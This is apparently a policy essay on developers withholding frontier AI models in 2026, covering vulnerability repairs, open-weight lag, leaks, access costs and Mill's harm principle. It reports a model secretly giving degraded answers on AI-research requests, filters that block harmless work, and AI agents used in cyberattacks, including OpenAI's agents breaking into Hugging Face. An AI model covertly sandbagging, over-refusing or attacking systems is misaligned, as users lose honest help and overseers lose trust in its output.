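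If open models take six to seven months to match a closed one, they would have matched Mythos Preview between early October and early November. AISI's range gives August to November, and the Stimson Center's gives October to early January. All of these dates may be too early, because Mythos Preview was far above the trend and AISI warns that its measurement can't predict whether open models will repeat such a large jump.

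It is hard to place GLM-5.3 relative to Mythos Preview. Counting back six to seven months from GLM-5.3's August debut gives January or February, well before Mythos Preview launched. Counting back from Epoch AI's October analysis gives March or April, around the time of the launch. Either way, attackers waited more than four months for an open-weight model equal to Mythos Preview, and quite possibly more than six.

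Part of that wait was Z.ai's own choice. Abdullahi reports in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that the company delayed publishing the weights while it finished safety work. In the meantime it gave the model only to selected security partners, much as Anthropic had done in April. The lag therefore depends on what open-weight developers decide to publish as well as what they can build, and a less cautious developer could shorten it by publishing sooner.

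### What the partners found and repaired

In its promised report on Project Glasswing, published after 45 days, Anthropic wrote that its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, found 2,000 flaws in its own systems, 400 of them high or critical. Several partners were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before.

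The report doesn't state how many of these flaws the partners repaired. It gives only signs of faster work, such as a Palo Alto Networks release with more than five times the usual number of repairs. The count of 10,000 may also overstate the danger. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, examined 1,752 open-source flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. They confirmed that about 91% were real, but that only 62% were high or critical.

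Anthropic has published much more about its separate search of open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. By 22 May it had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them. It gave three reasons for the low number: maintainers were still early in the 90 days they normally get before a flaw becomes public, some had fixed flaws without announcing it, and many already had too much work. Some had asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

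The number of reported flaws awaiting repair tripled between late May and 2 November, from 1,499 to 4,458, even though the share repaired doubled from 6% to 12%. By the later date, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws of every severity and knew of 629 repairs, up from 97 in late May. Claude models had flagged nearly 38,000 possible flaws in total, but outside firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them. Checking the reports takes people, so Anthropic was holding many confirmed flaws that it had not yet passed on.

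Even these figures may overstate the programme's success. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a flaw as repaired once the software's maintainers have produced a fix, whether or not users have installed it. Attackers can study a published fix to work out how to attack users who have not installed it. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could exploit Firefox flaws whose fixes Mozilla had published in its code but not yet sent to users. Faster repairs are therefore of limited use unless updates also reach users faster.

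Outsiders have struggled to check Anthropic's numbers. In June, Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that something about the data seemed "fishy", and objected that the company asked people to trust it without giving details. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared Anthropic's dashboard with its public ledger of flaws after an update in late August. The dashboard showed 421 repairs, while the ledger showed 202. Maintainers had repaired 18 of the published flaws before Anthropic reported them. Among flaws rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

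Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, but anyone can repeat these comparisons. They show that the number of repairs is a much better measure of the benefit than the number of discoveries. By that measure, the results for open-source software are modest, though the comparisons don't suggest that the flaws are imaginary.

Companies have repaired flaws in their own code much faster than open-source maintainers have. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, customers used it to repair more than 2,100 flaws, over three times as many as the maintainers had repaired by November. They used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that was already public. A company's engineers can change its code as soon as they find a flaw, while a volunteer has to receive a report, judge it and find time to act on it.

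### How much depended on Mythos

Epoch AI's review was less conclusive about whether Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at finding flaws, as opposed to exploiting them. In April, 21 large organisations published 142% more high- and critical-severity flaws than their 2025 average, and in May 262% more. The increase coincided with Mythos Preview's launch, but also with up to $100 million in credits from Anthropic and additional money from OpenAI's programme. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for an equally large search.

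Some evidence suggests that other AI tools could have found some of the same flaws as Mythos Preview. The security company AISLE claims that even small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to advertise the model, although recognising a flaw in a chosen piece of code is easier than finding it among millions of lines. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already searched their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview flagged five more flaws, but only one was a real security problem, and it was minor. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found more than the earlier tools had.

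Curl is one of the most heavily checked programs in the world, so most other software probably had more flaws left to find. Users also said Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws mattered. That could help a lot when the people who check reports are the scarcest resource.

If public models could already find many software flaws, defenders without Mythos Preview could still start repairs, and attackers could start searching. Withholding the model mainly denied attackers its greater skill at turning a flaw into a working attack. Counts of repairs don't measure this benefit. Epoch AI thought that wide access to this skill would probably force everyone to repair software much faster to avoid a large rise in successful attacks.

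### How much a head start can cover

The value of a head start depends on how quickly people repair the flaws. If they repair half of the remaining flaws every *h* days, the share repaired after *t* days is 1 − 2^(−*t*/*h*). A head start of 63 days, the time until Fable's public release, is long enough to repair 52% of the flaws if *h* is 60 days, but only 22% if *h* is 180 days. A head start of 180 days, which is close to the newest estimate of the open-weight lag, raises those shares to 88% and 50%.

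Anthropic's counts allow a rough estimate of the real half-life for open-source projects. In the 164 days between 22 May and 2 November, maintainers made 532 known repairs while an average of about 3,000 reports were waiting. That is about 0.11% of the waiting reports each day, or a half-life of roughly 640 days. This estimate is probably too long, because Anthropic misses some repairs and some reports are false alarms or describe flaws that aren't worth fixing. If half of all the reports needed no repair, the half-life would be about 280 days.

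| Half-life of unrepaired flaws | Repaired after 63 days | Repaired after 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days (illustration) | 52% | 88% |
| 180 days (illustration) | 22% | 50% |
| 280 days (estimate if half the reports need no repair) | 14% | 36% |
| 640 days (estimate from all reports) | 7% | 18% |

The estimates suggest that a 63-day head start did little for open-source software. Anthropic also reported in May that maintainers took an average of two weeks to repair a serious flaw, but that average can't include flaws that are still unrepaired. A half-life of 60 days is more plausible for a large company with its own security staff.

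A system can remain open to attack even after maintainers have repaired most of its flaws, because an attacker may need only one. If a program has ten serious flaws with a half-life of 60 days, and each repair is independent of the others, the chance that maintainers have repaired all ten is about 0.1% after 63 days and about 26% after 180 days. Maintainers can reduce the risk by starting with the flaws that would do the most damage, which is a good reason for Anthropic to send the most serious reports first.

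### Leaks and substitutes

Withholding a model delays attackers only if they can't get it another way. Access controls on Mythos Preview failed on its launch day, when unauthorised users reached it through a vendor. This was less serious than a theft of the weights would have been, because Anthropic could cut off an intruder it had detected. Still, more people can have access than a developer has approved, and each new partner or vendor adds another account to protect.

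Attackers can also use a weaker model that nobody has withheld. In August, Axios reported that researchers at the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents used in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Such models can also be cheaper to run. AISI estimated that one long test on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was less capable, but an attacker targeting thousands of poorly protected organisations may care more about price. The safeguards in these open models barely slowed AISI's testers.

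On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. The centre described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind. It said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

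Critics of withholding can fairly point out that the rise came while the developers were restricting their strongest models. Identity checks on the original customer won't stop resold access, and the American developers have no control over cheap open models. But if ordinary precautions would have stopped nearly all of these attacks, the attackers probably didn't need a model like Mythos Preview. Withholding it could not have prevented attacks of that kind. The restriction was meant to prevent more capable attacks, which the centre did not report seeing in large numbers.

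Substitutes help defenders too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in the summer. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a defence that stops one attack can protect against millions more. A critic quoted in the article replies that a criminal gang can change its tactics within a week while a hospital can't. Both can be right, since Hugging Face employs many AI engineers and most hospitals employ none.

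### What would have happened otherwise

This evidence does not show how many attacks withholding prevented, because nobody can know what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April 2026. The autumn rise might have been much larger, or it might have been smaller if wider access had led more organisations to repair their software in time. Some sceptics noted that GPT-5.5's public release had not caused a catastrophe, but that is weak evidence of what an unfiltered Mythos Preview would have done, because GPT-5.5 had filters and was worse at exploiting flaws.

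The repairs are also hard to credit to withholding. Anthropic could have paid for the same search and sent the same reports while also selling a filtered version of the model in April. Some maintainers would have found the flaws themselves, as they did with the 18 in Garrity's comparison. OpenAI might have made different choices about GPT-5.5 if its main rival had not recently withheld a model.

Extending the repair calculation shows which unknown matters most. If the half-life is *h* days, a flaw stays unrepaired for an average of *h*/ln 2 days, or about 1.44*h*. A head start of *t* days cuts the average time that attackers with an equal model can use a flaw to 1.44*h* × 2^(−*t*/*h*) days. In the table, *h* is assumed to be 180 days while only selected partners have the model. The table compares open release in April with head starts of 63 and 180 days, under different assumptions about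 how wide access affects the speed of repairs.

| Assumption | Exposure with open release | After a 63-day head start | After a 180-day head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide access doesn't speed up repairs | 260 days | 204 days | 130 days |
| Wide access cuts the half-life to 60 days, and defenders get it when attackers do | 87 days | 68 days | 43 days |
| Wide access would cut the half-life to 60 days, but most defenders still lack it when attackers catch up | 87 days | 204 days | 130 days |

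A head start helps in the first two cases, and a longer one helps more. In the third case, a head start does more harm than open release, because attackers obtain an equal model while most of the people who could repair the software are still waiting for one. A developer can avoid this by widening access before attackers catch up. Anthropic partly did so with Fable 5 in June, but Fable's filters also block some defensive work.

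Evidence from open-source projects supports the first assumption, since maintainers had enough reports but lacked the time and people to handle them. Claude Security's customers made repairs faster, which supports the other assumptions, at least for companies that can change their own code. The calculation also leaves out differences in severity, attackers who already know about a flaw, and the harm a model might do outside computer security.

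Researchers could eventually replace some of these assumptions with data. Anthropic's ledger records when it committed to each finding, and later entries add when it told the maintainers and when they repaired the flaw. If investigators can establish when attackers first used the same flaws, they can count how many repairs came before the attacks. They could also compare Glasswing's partners with similar companies that applied later or were refused, but Anthropic chose partners whose software was unusually important, so the two groups would have differed from the start.

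## Who loses when access is restricted

Even if a head start prevents attacks overall, it may harm people other than those it protects. Some of the harm is already visible, such as a biologist's blocked requests or a volunteer's backlog of flaw reports. Most claims about lost innovation and countries falling behind are predictions.

### AI researchers and the hidden limit

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, most of its filters notified users when a weaker model took over. Another limit applied to work on building the largest language models, such as designing AI chips or the systems that train a model across many computers. Fable still answered these requests, but Anthropic made the answers worse without telling the user.

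The Stimson Center mistakenly describes this as a limit on distillation. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the passage from the system card, the safety document that Anthropic published with the model. The passage lists distillation among the subjects on which users would see a notice. For the hidden limit, Anthropic could rewrite the user's request before it reached the model, adjust the model's internal activity as it ran, or retrain a small part of its parameters.

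Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The effect on those organisations could have been large. If each sent an average amount of traffic, Fable would have given weakened answers to 30% or more of their requests. The real share was probably lower, because a company that trains models is likely to use Claude much more than the average customer.

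*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that protests began within hours, both from open-source researchers and from safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling" and anti-science. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic was using its top model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same, which would widen its lead. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy greatly strengthened the argument that labs use safety to justify monopoly.

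By 11 June Anthropic had apologised and made the limit visible. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records that Fable now passes such requests to an Opus model, as it does in the other blocked fields. But the restriction remains. Anthropic says it worries that Claude could speed up developers whose safeguards are weaker than its own, though it admits it is unsure how serious this risk is. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but wanted the company to drop this kind of refusal entirely.

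A visible limit does much less harm than a hidden one, because researchers who see a notice can switch to another tool instead of unknowingly collecting spoiled results. Someone testing how well Fable writes training code, for example, might have published a low score as a fact about the model's ability, not knowing that Anthropic had lowered it on purpose. The policy lasted only about two days, so it probably spoiled few results, but it gave outside testers a reason to wonder about later results.

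Outsiders can't repeat some of Anthropic's tests, which is the more lasting loss. The company ran some on Mythos 5 without safeguards and others on Fable 5 with them, but the public can use only Fable. In June, Anthropic concluded that the model was still well below its human engineers at AI research. METR's outside tests supported this, so readers don't have to rely on Anthropic alone. But a university group that doubted the conclusion could not check it properly, because Fable redirects some of the relevant work to a weaker model.

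### Biologists and security researchers

When a biologist's question triggers Fable's filter, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, so the biologist loses the difference in quality between the two models. In a similar comparison, done blind, Anthropic's scientists preferred Mythos 5's hypotheses in molecular biology to those of Opus-class models about 80% of the time. The judges worked for Anthropic, but the result suggests that a blocked biologist usually gets the worse answer. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5 made parts of its drug-design work about ten times faster and produced strong candidates for 9 of 14 target proteins. Biologists without approval can't benefit from this ability or check the claim.

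This loss doesn't show in Fable's low average switching rate. If one user in 25 works in a blocked field and the filter interrupts all of that person's sessions, the average is still only 4%.

Anthropic blocks so much because it thinks an unfiltered Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It judged that the model fell below its threshold for helping to create new kinds of biological or chemical weapon, but found this much less clear than for earlier models. In one test, Mythos-class models predicted how a genetic change would affect the outer shell of a virus used to deliver gene therapy. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. A filter that checks only the question often can't distinguish the two purposes, so checking who is asking makes sense in biology. But Anthropic planned to start its biology programme with only "a small number of researchers".

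Security researchers without approval are in a similar position. The filters reduce Fable 5's performance on security tests to about the level of Opus 4.8, so they work with roughly the previous generation of model. Harmless requests also trigger the filters. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic a month earlier and praised the release, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

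Verification lifts these limits, but Anthropic's rule on business registrations can keep a new, little-known testing firm out of Red Team Access for up to a year. The company's target times, which it currently misses for that tier, don't show how many applicants it rejects or how much defensive work stops while they wait. Without those numbers, nobody outside the companies can tell how much of a barrier verification is.

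### Open-source maintainers

Many open-source maintainers need time more than they need a model. Anthropic's $4 million in cash for open-source security is about $790 for each flaw it had reported by 2 November. That would be reasonable pay in many countries if a maintainer could check and repair a flaw in a day, but if the work took five days, it would come to less than $160 a day.

Even this comparison is too favorable to the arrangement, because the money went to foundations for general security work, and a volunteer who received a report may have got none of it. Anthropic's usage credits had a far higher nominal value. They can pay for a model to draft a repair, but someone who knows the software still has to decide whether it is safe.

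Maintainers did not ask for this work, and most of the benefit goes to other people. A company that builds a product on free software gets the repairs without paying for them, so maintainers have a stronger case for funding than the other groups here. Their case for open access is weaker, because opening Mythos to everyone would probably make the backlog worse. Many more people would report flaws, often without the outside review that Anthropic pays for.

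### Mathematics

Developers withhold models because of their models' abilities in fields like hacking and biology. The same models are the best at mathematics, so mathematicians lose access to them because of abilities they have no wish to use.

On 20 November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann posed the problem in 1859. It concerns where a certain function equals zero, which helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Alpöge published 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several checking programs. Alessandro Maria Masullo had already shared part of a rival proof, written without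 AI. It is now a 900-page draft that mathematicians are still examining.

Claude's part in the result continued earlier work. In August, Anthropic described how an unreleased research version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis, but had improved on a related result in the process. Anthropic staff, including Alpöge, then examined the findings. A mathematician outside Anthropic with an equally good idea could not have used that model to work on it.

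OpenAI also used an unreleased model to solve the Navier–Stokes problem in September. The problem concerns the equations of fluid flow and carries a million-dollar prize. Willison recounts in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had worked on related problems for almost a year, making extensive use of Claude and of OpenAI's coding tool, before they had a breakthrough on 15 August. OpenAI began its own effort on 1 September, after hearing a rumour about such work, and announced a solution a week later.

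The unreleased model was only one of OpenAI's advantages. OpenAI had also heard that a solution might be within reach, and it used computing power worth an estimated $10 million or more, according to Woit's *A Modest Proposal* (2026). The competition continued after OpenAI's announcement. In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result, though one of them works for a frontier lab.

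| Date in 2026 | Result | Model | Could the public use it then? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 July | Disproof of the Jacobian conjecture | Claude Fable 5 | Yes |
| By 1 August | Ten problems on which the main result had not advanced for at least a decade | Internal version of OpenAI's Astra | No |
| 8 September | Solution to the Navier–Stokes problem | Unreleased OpenAI model | No |
| 20 November | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Unreleased Claude model | No |

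Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* describes the Jacobian result, which shows that a public model can also settle a famous question. The mathematician was again Alpöge, but anyone could have given the public model Fable the same problem.

Because the labs publish their proofs, other mathematicians can check and build on them. But they can't ask the model that produced them their own questions, and they often don't learn how the labs used it. Woit, who works in Columbia University's mathematics department, wants labs to publish their prompts and describe their methods and training data, much as experimental scientists describe their equipment. This would help others apply the methods to models they can use and help settle disputes over who had an idea first.

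A group of mathematicians that advises OpenAI went further in a statement that Woit quotes. It objects that the wider scientific community can't use the labs' models and writes, "we ask them to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models". A lab could meet this request by releasing the model or by ending the tests. Ending the tests would make competition fairer, but it would give nobody a better tool and would delay some results.

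Some outsiders get access to new models shortly before release. Timothy Gowers, who won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, has contacts in OpenAI's mathematics group. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) says the company usually gives him new models only a few days early. Less eminent mathematicians can expect to wait until release day.

On 11 September, three days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 Fields medallists published a declaration arguing that AI companies harm mathematics by treating its problems as a benchmark. Gowers, also a Fields medallist, did not sign it. *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* (Howlett, 2026) explains that the signatories see human understanding as the goal of mathematics and fear that mass-produced proofs will damage the culture that creates that understanding. Within a week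 the declaration had more than 7,000 signatures.

That is strong evidence of alarm in the field, but most of the alarm is not about access. If every mathematician had the labs' best models, proofs would appear even faster. Gowers agrees that mathematics faces a crisis, but he objects that many mathematicians, himself included, care most about solving problems. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replies that what counts as understanding has always changed with new methods. *25 Fields-Medaillen gegen das Benchmark-Rennen* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Terence Tao, one of the signatories, acknowledged that they wrote the text within a week and had no time to consult more widely.

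### Approval and price

A small firm may be unable to use a model because the developer won't approve the firm or because the firm can't afford the model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, so a firm that can afford Fable but can't get Mythos is being held back by approval. Price is the obstacle for a student who relies on a subscription, because Anthropic planned to charge subscribers extra for Fable after its first two weeks.

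OpenAI spent less than $2,000 on each of the ten problems that Astra solved, according to Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Many university departments could have afforded that, but only OpenAI had the model. Willison points out that the true cost of such research is higher, because the figure leaves out what OpenAI spent on problems that Astra failed to solve, which the company did not disclose. Almost no department could have afforded the $10 million for Navier–Stokes, even if the model had been on sale.

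The remedies differ too. A developer can approve more users without building anything, at least while there are few of them, but lowering prices requires more chips or someone to pay the difference. Free accounts help only the people who receive them. Gowers gets free use of OpenAI's Pro models after release, but a graduate student without his reputation is unlikely to receive the same offer.

For most small firms, the measured loss so far is modest. Fable performs about as well as Mythos outside the blocked fields. The payment company Stripe told Anthropic that Fable had made a change across 50 million lines of code in a day, which would have taken a team more than two months by hand. A small competitor of Stripe could buy the same model. The losses would grow if developers stopped releasing such models altogether, as some of their staff want, or if Anthropic's pause on new releases lasted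 a long time.

### Countries outside the United States

Before Anthropic released Fable, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, predicted a much larger loss. His *Cut Off* argues that access to the best models will soon be scarce and selective because of security, computing power and American politics, and that these pressures reinforce one another.

Developers restrict models to prevent misuse, but Leicht expects them to become stricter still because of distillation, which lets competitors copy a model. A company can't easily recover the cost of a model that a competitor copies within six months, so it has reason to check customers more closely and to treat some countries as too risky. Scarce computing power also makes foreign customers less valuable. Microsoft can sell another software licence at almost no cost, while a new AI customer takes up chips that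 somebody else wants. A large foreign market therefore has less bargaining power over an AI company than it had over Microsoft.

Leicht also expects the US government to use its control of access for other purposes. The NSA has no duty to spread AI fairly around the world, and it may prefer to exploit software flaws before anyone repairs them. The Trump administration tends to link unrelated disputes, for example by raising food standards in talks about technology. An ally with faultless security could still lose access during a trade dispute.

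Leicht predicts that a new model will go first to US security agencies and then to trusted defenders, mostly American. Other firms will follow after passing strict checks. Everyone else will get it months later, often through limited products and without enough computing power to use it well.

Later events partly support this. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went first to US officials and then to about 20 approved partners, as Leicht would have expected, but the public got access only 13 days later. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's paused models fit his prediction better, because neither company has given a release date. His claim that frontier capability becomes more expensive from month to month is less well supported. Mythos 5 came out two months after Mythos Preview, cost 60% less, and was roughly as good or better in most uses.

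In a spring analysis, the think tank ORF Middle East found that Anthropic had not publicly named any company from outside the US as a Project Glasswing partner. The June expansion added organisations from more than 15 countries, but it still left out most of the world, and foreign partners remained dependent on the US government. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, the host cited a Wired report that one reason for the June export controls was Anthropic's decision to give Mythos to SK Telecom, a South Korean company that US officials linked to China. If the report is right, giving access to a firm from an allied country was part of the reason everyone lost it.

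Officials abroad had begun to react well before June. Germany's central bank publicly called for European access to Mythos, and the European Central Bank called in risk officers from the eurozone's lenders. The Swiss financial regulator warned instead that uncontrolled, wide availability of such models would be a "systemic risk". These positions are compatible, since a regulator can want its banks to have the model while keeping it from criminals.

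In India, Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman held an emergency meeting on 23 April and told banks to share information about threats as they appeared. Singapore's financial authority summoned the heads of major banks. On 5 May Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, told Singapore's parliament that the government had no direct access to Anthropic's Mythos model and should not assume it would get early access to every frontier model. Neither government could make Anthropic share the model, so they mostly prepared for attacks without it.

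The June shutdown showed that a country could also lose a model its people already used. The order applied only to foreigners, but the way it was enforced cut Americans off from Fable too. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that the shutdown therefore did not put foreigners at a disadvantage. That was true for Fable, but with better identity checks, Americans could have kept it while everyone else lost it. US organisations were also the first outside users to get Mythos 5 back.

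Like RUSI, the Stimson Center expects such episodes to push countries towards Chinese models. Many were already moving that way. ORF Middle East reports that Chinese models handled over 45% of weekly traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, by April 2026, up from less than 2% in October 2024. Most of that growth came before Anthropic withheld anything, so restriction can't have caused it. Price is a more likely reason, since DeepSeek's V4 models cost about a seventh as much as Claude Opus 4.7. OpenRouter's customers can easily switch models, so the figures may overstate the change elsewhere. A country that adopts Chinese open weights still can't see the training data or rule out a hidden backdoor.

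As an alternative, Leicht proposes that allies build data centres for American AI companies in return for guaranteed access on the same terms as US customers. A country might offer a gigawatt of capacity within one to two years. The companies would then have reason to lobby Washington against any restriction that made them break the contract. Leicht accepts that this would mainly protect ordinary commercial access. To join a programme like Glasswing, a country's firms would also have to meet American security standards, including on ties to China.

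He estimates that an independent frontier model would cost about $500 billion over four years, which a coalition of rich democracies could afford but might not want to pay. Neither plan offers much to a poor country with little electricity to spare. The Stimson Center argues that open models are often cheaper for such countries and easier to adapt to local needs, so limits on open models would hurt them more than limits on Mythos do.

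### Who receives the protection

Repairs reach many more people than the models do. When Mozilla repairs a flaw in Firefox, users in Lagos and California get the same update without applying to Anthropic for access. The public also gains when an attack doesn't happen, although nobody can count those cases. A small hospital with no security staff could do little with Mythos, so it may gain more if criminals can't use the model than if it had access itself.

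These benefits depend on which software the approved users examine. Products used worldwide get a lot of attention, but a payment system used only by one country's banks may get none unless its makers have access to a strong model. This gives India and Germany a practical reason to want access for their own institutions. A fix doesn't help owners of old phones if the manufacturer no longer sends updates, and publishing it may even help people attack those phones.

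Preventing a biological attack protects people more evenly. If filters stop someone from starting an epidemic, everyone benefits, and countries with weak health systems may benefit most. But the filters also hinder biologists and may delay new treatments for patients. Those patients won't know that a filter caused the delay, so they are less likely to complain than the biologists.

Keeping mathematicians from using a model adds almost no protection in itself. Fable shows that a developer can block dangerous subjects and leave mathematics open if the filters work. Mathematicians who can't use a newer model are therefore waiting for Anthropic to improve its filters for other subjects.

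Project Glasswing's partners gain the most. Like everyone else, they benefit if there are fewer attacks, but they can also tell customers that they have searched their products for vulnerabilities with one of the strongest models available. A smaller competitor can't make that claim without the same approval.

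## What could make a decision about others' readiness legitimate

Project Glasswing's partners gain more from restricted access than a volunteer maintainer or an Indian bank does. Better data could measure that difference but could not settle who has the right to restrict access. Someone who accepts every estimate of attacks prevented can still ask why Anthropic or the White House should decide for people who never consented. The answer depends partly on whom the restriction protects, since "not ready" can mean that users would hurt themselves or that they would hurt others.

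### Protecting users and protecting everyone else

*Paternalism* (2002), the philosopher Gerald Dworkin's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines paternalism as limiting a person's liberty or autonomy without their consent, and only because one believes it will benefit them. Laws that make motorcyclists wear helmets are a familiar example.

Under the harm principle, which John Stuart Mill argued for in *On Liberty* (1859), society may use force or social pressure against competent adults only "to prevent harm to others". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill’s Moral and Political Philosophy* gives two of Mill's reasons for rejecting paternalism: rulers will abuse the power, and even well-meaning rulers usually judge what is good for a person less well than that person does. Neither reason supports giving a model to someone who wants to use it to attack a hospital,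 because the patients bear the risk.

| Reason for restricting a model | Who would suffer the harm | Kind of reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers could use it to break into computers | Owners and users of those computers | Harm to others |
| Someone could use it to make a biological weapon | Possibly anyone | Harm to others |
| A competitor could copy it and release the copy without safeguards | People attacked with the copy, and the developer, which loses sales | Harm to others, mixed with self-interest |
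| It could speed up less careful AI developers | People harmed by later models | Harm to others, but indirect |
| The developer is short of computing power | Nobody | Neither |
| It might damage its own users' files or work | Users | Paternalistic, if they knowingly accept the risk |

Most of the reasons developers have given concern harm to others, whichever of the three meanings of "not ready" they have in mind. Distillation is a mixed case. Anthropic said in June that it feared developers in authoritarian countries would release copies without safeguards, which could harm third parties. But Anthropic also loses customers to distilled models, and Mill thought people who lose out in fair competition have no claim to protection. Using thousands of fraudulent accounts is not fair competition, so Anthropic has a legitimate complaint about that, though only about its own losses.

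Fable 5's limit on help with frontier AI research is harder to defend. Such help could cause harm only if a researcher used it to build a stronger model and someone then misused that model or lost control of it. Anthropic would benefit immediately from slower competitors, whether or not the limit prevented any harm.

Purely paternalistic reasons are rare. A developer would have one if it refused to sell an unreliable agent to a company that understood the risk to its own files and wanted the agent anyway. OpenAI's minimum age of 18 for individual applicants may be partly paternalistic, but Mill exempted children from his rule.

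A company that declines to sell something may not be interfering with anyone's liberty. Dworkin gives the example of a father who distrusts one child with money and leaves that child's share to another child to manage. The first child had no legal claim to the inheritance, and nobody has a legal claim to Mythos 5 either. The harm principle therefore applies most directly to governments, which can compel people. But Mill also meant it to cover social pressure and power within families, and a refusal limits people more when they have no substitute.

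### How much the harm principle allows

Mill thought harm to others was a reason to restrict someone but not always a sufficient one, because the restriction may do more harm than it prevents. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry suggests that the required probability should fall as the possible harm grows. If a restriction costs other people *C* and would fully prevent a harm of size *H*, it is worth imposing when the probability of that harm is above *C*/*H*. A $10 million restriction is therefore worth imposing if the probability is above 1% for a $1 billion harm, or above 0.01% for a $100 billion harm.

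If a catastrophe is large enough, even a probability too small to measure would justify almost any restriction. Harcourt (1999), in *The Collapse of the Harm Principle*, describes a similar problem in American disputes over drugs, pornography and minor crime. Each side had learned to argue that the other's position caused harm, and the principle offered no way to decide which harms mattered most. *The Hollowness of the Harm Principle* (2004) goes further and calls the principle an "empty vessel" that advocates fill with their own views.

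The philosopher Joseph Raz raises another objection. Tahzib explains in *What is the Explanatory Role of the Harm Principle?* that, for Raz, people can't judge what counts as harm until they have decided who has which rights. On this view, when a lab keeps its best model to itself, a mathematician is harmed rather than merely disappointed only if she had a claim to use it.

These objections make the principle less useful for choosing between two harms, but it can still rule out some reasons for a restriction. For example, a developer that is merely short of chips can't defend a restriction by appealing to harm, and should give the shortage as its reason. *Harm Principles* also points out that philosophers have defended many versions of the principle, and that a given objection affects only some of them.

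Most people stopped by a filter would hurt nobody. On one reading of Mill, society may restrict only conduct that causes harm or belongs to a type that tends to cause it. On a broader reading, society may also restrict harmless conduct when doing so prevents harm. *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention* argues that Mill did not limit interference to the immediate cause of harm, since he wanted stronger action against buyers of stolen goods as well as thieves. A filter on questions about viruses could satisfy either reading, because such questions belong to a type that tends to cause harm, even when the biologist asking them is harmless.

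Mill added a condition about fairness in his evidence to a Royal Commission in 1870. He opposed the Contagious Diseases Acts, which restricted prostitutes to limit the spread of infection, and he objected especially to singling out the women while leaving alone their male clients, who also infected people. A lab that blocks outside biologists while its own staff do the same work without filters needs to justify the difference. Background checks and close monitoring of staff could justify it, but employment at the lab is not enough.

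### What knowing best entitles a developer to

Anthropic probably knows better than anyone how often Mythos 5 can turn a software flaw into a working attack. The political philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for concluding that experts should be in charge because they have such knowledge. "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" he asked in *Cato Unbound* (2006), when debating the economist Bryan Caplan about whether economists should get extra votes. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund accepts that some people know much better than others what should be done, but denies that this alone gives them authority.

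In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Caplan argued that "because I know best" is a more satisfactory reason than "because there are more of us". Estlund wrote in *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that there can be a good answer to what makes someone a legitimate boss, but that knowing best isn't one.

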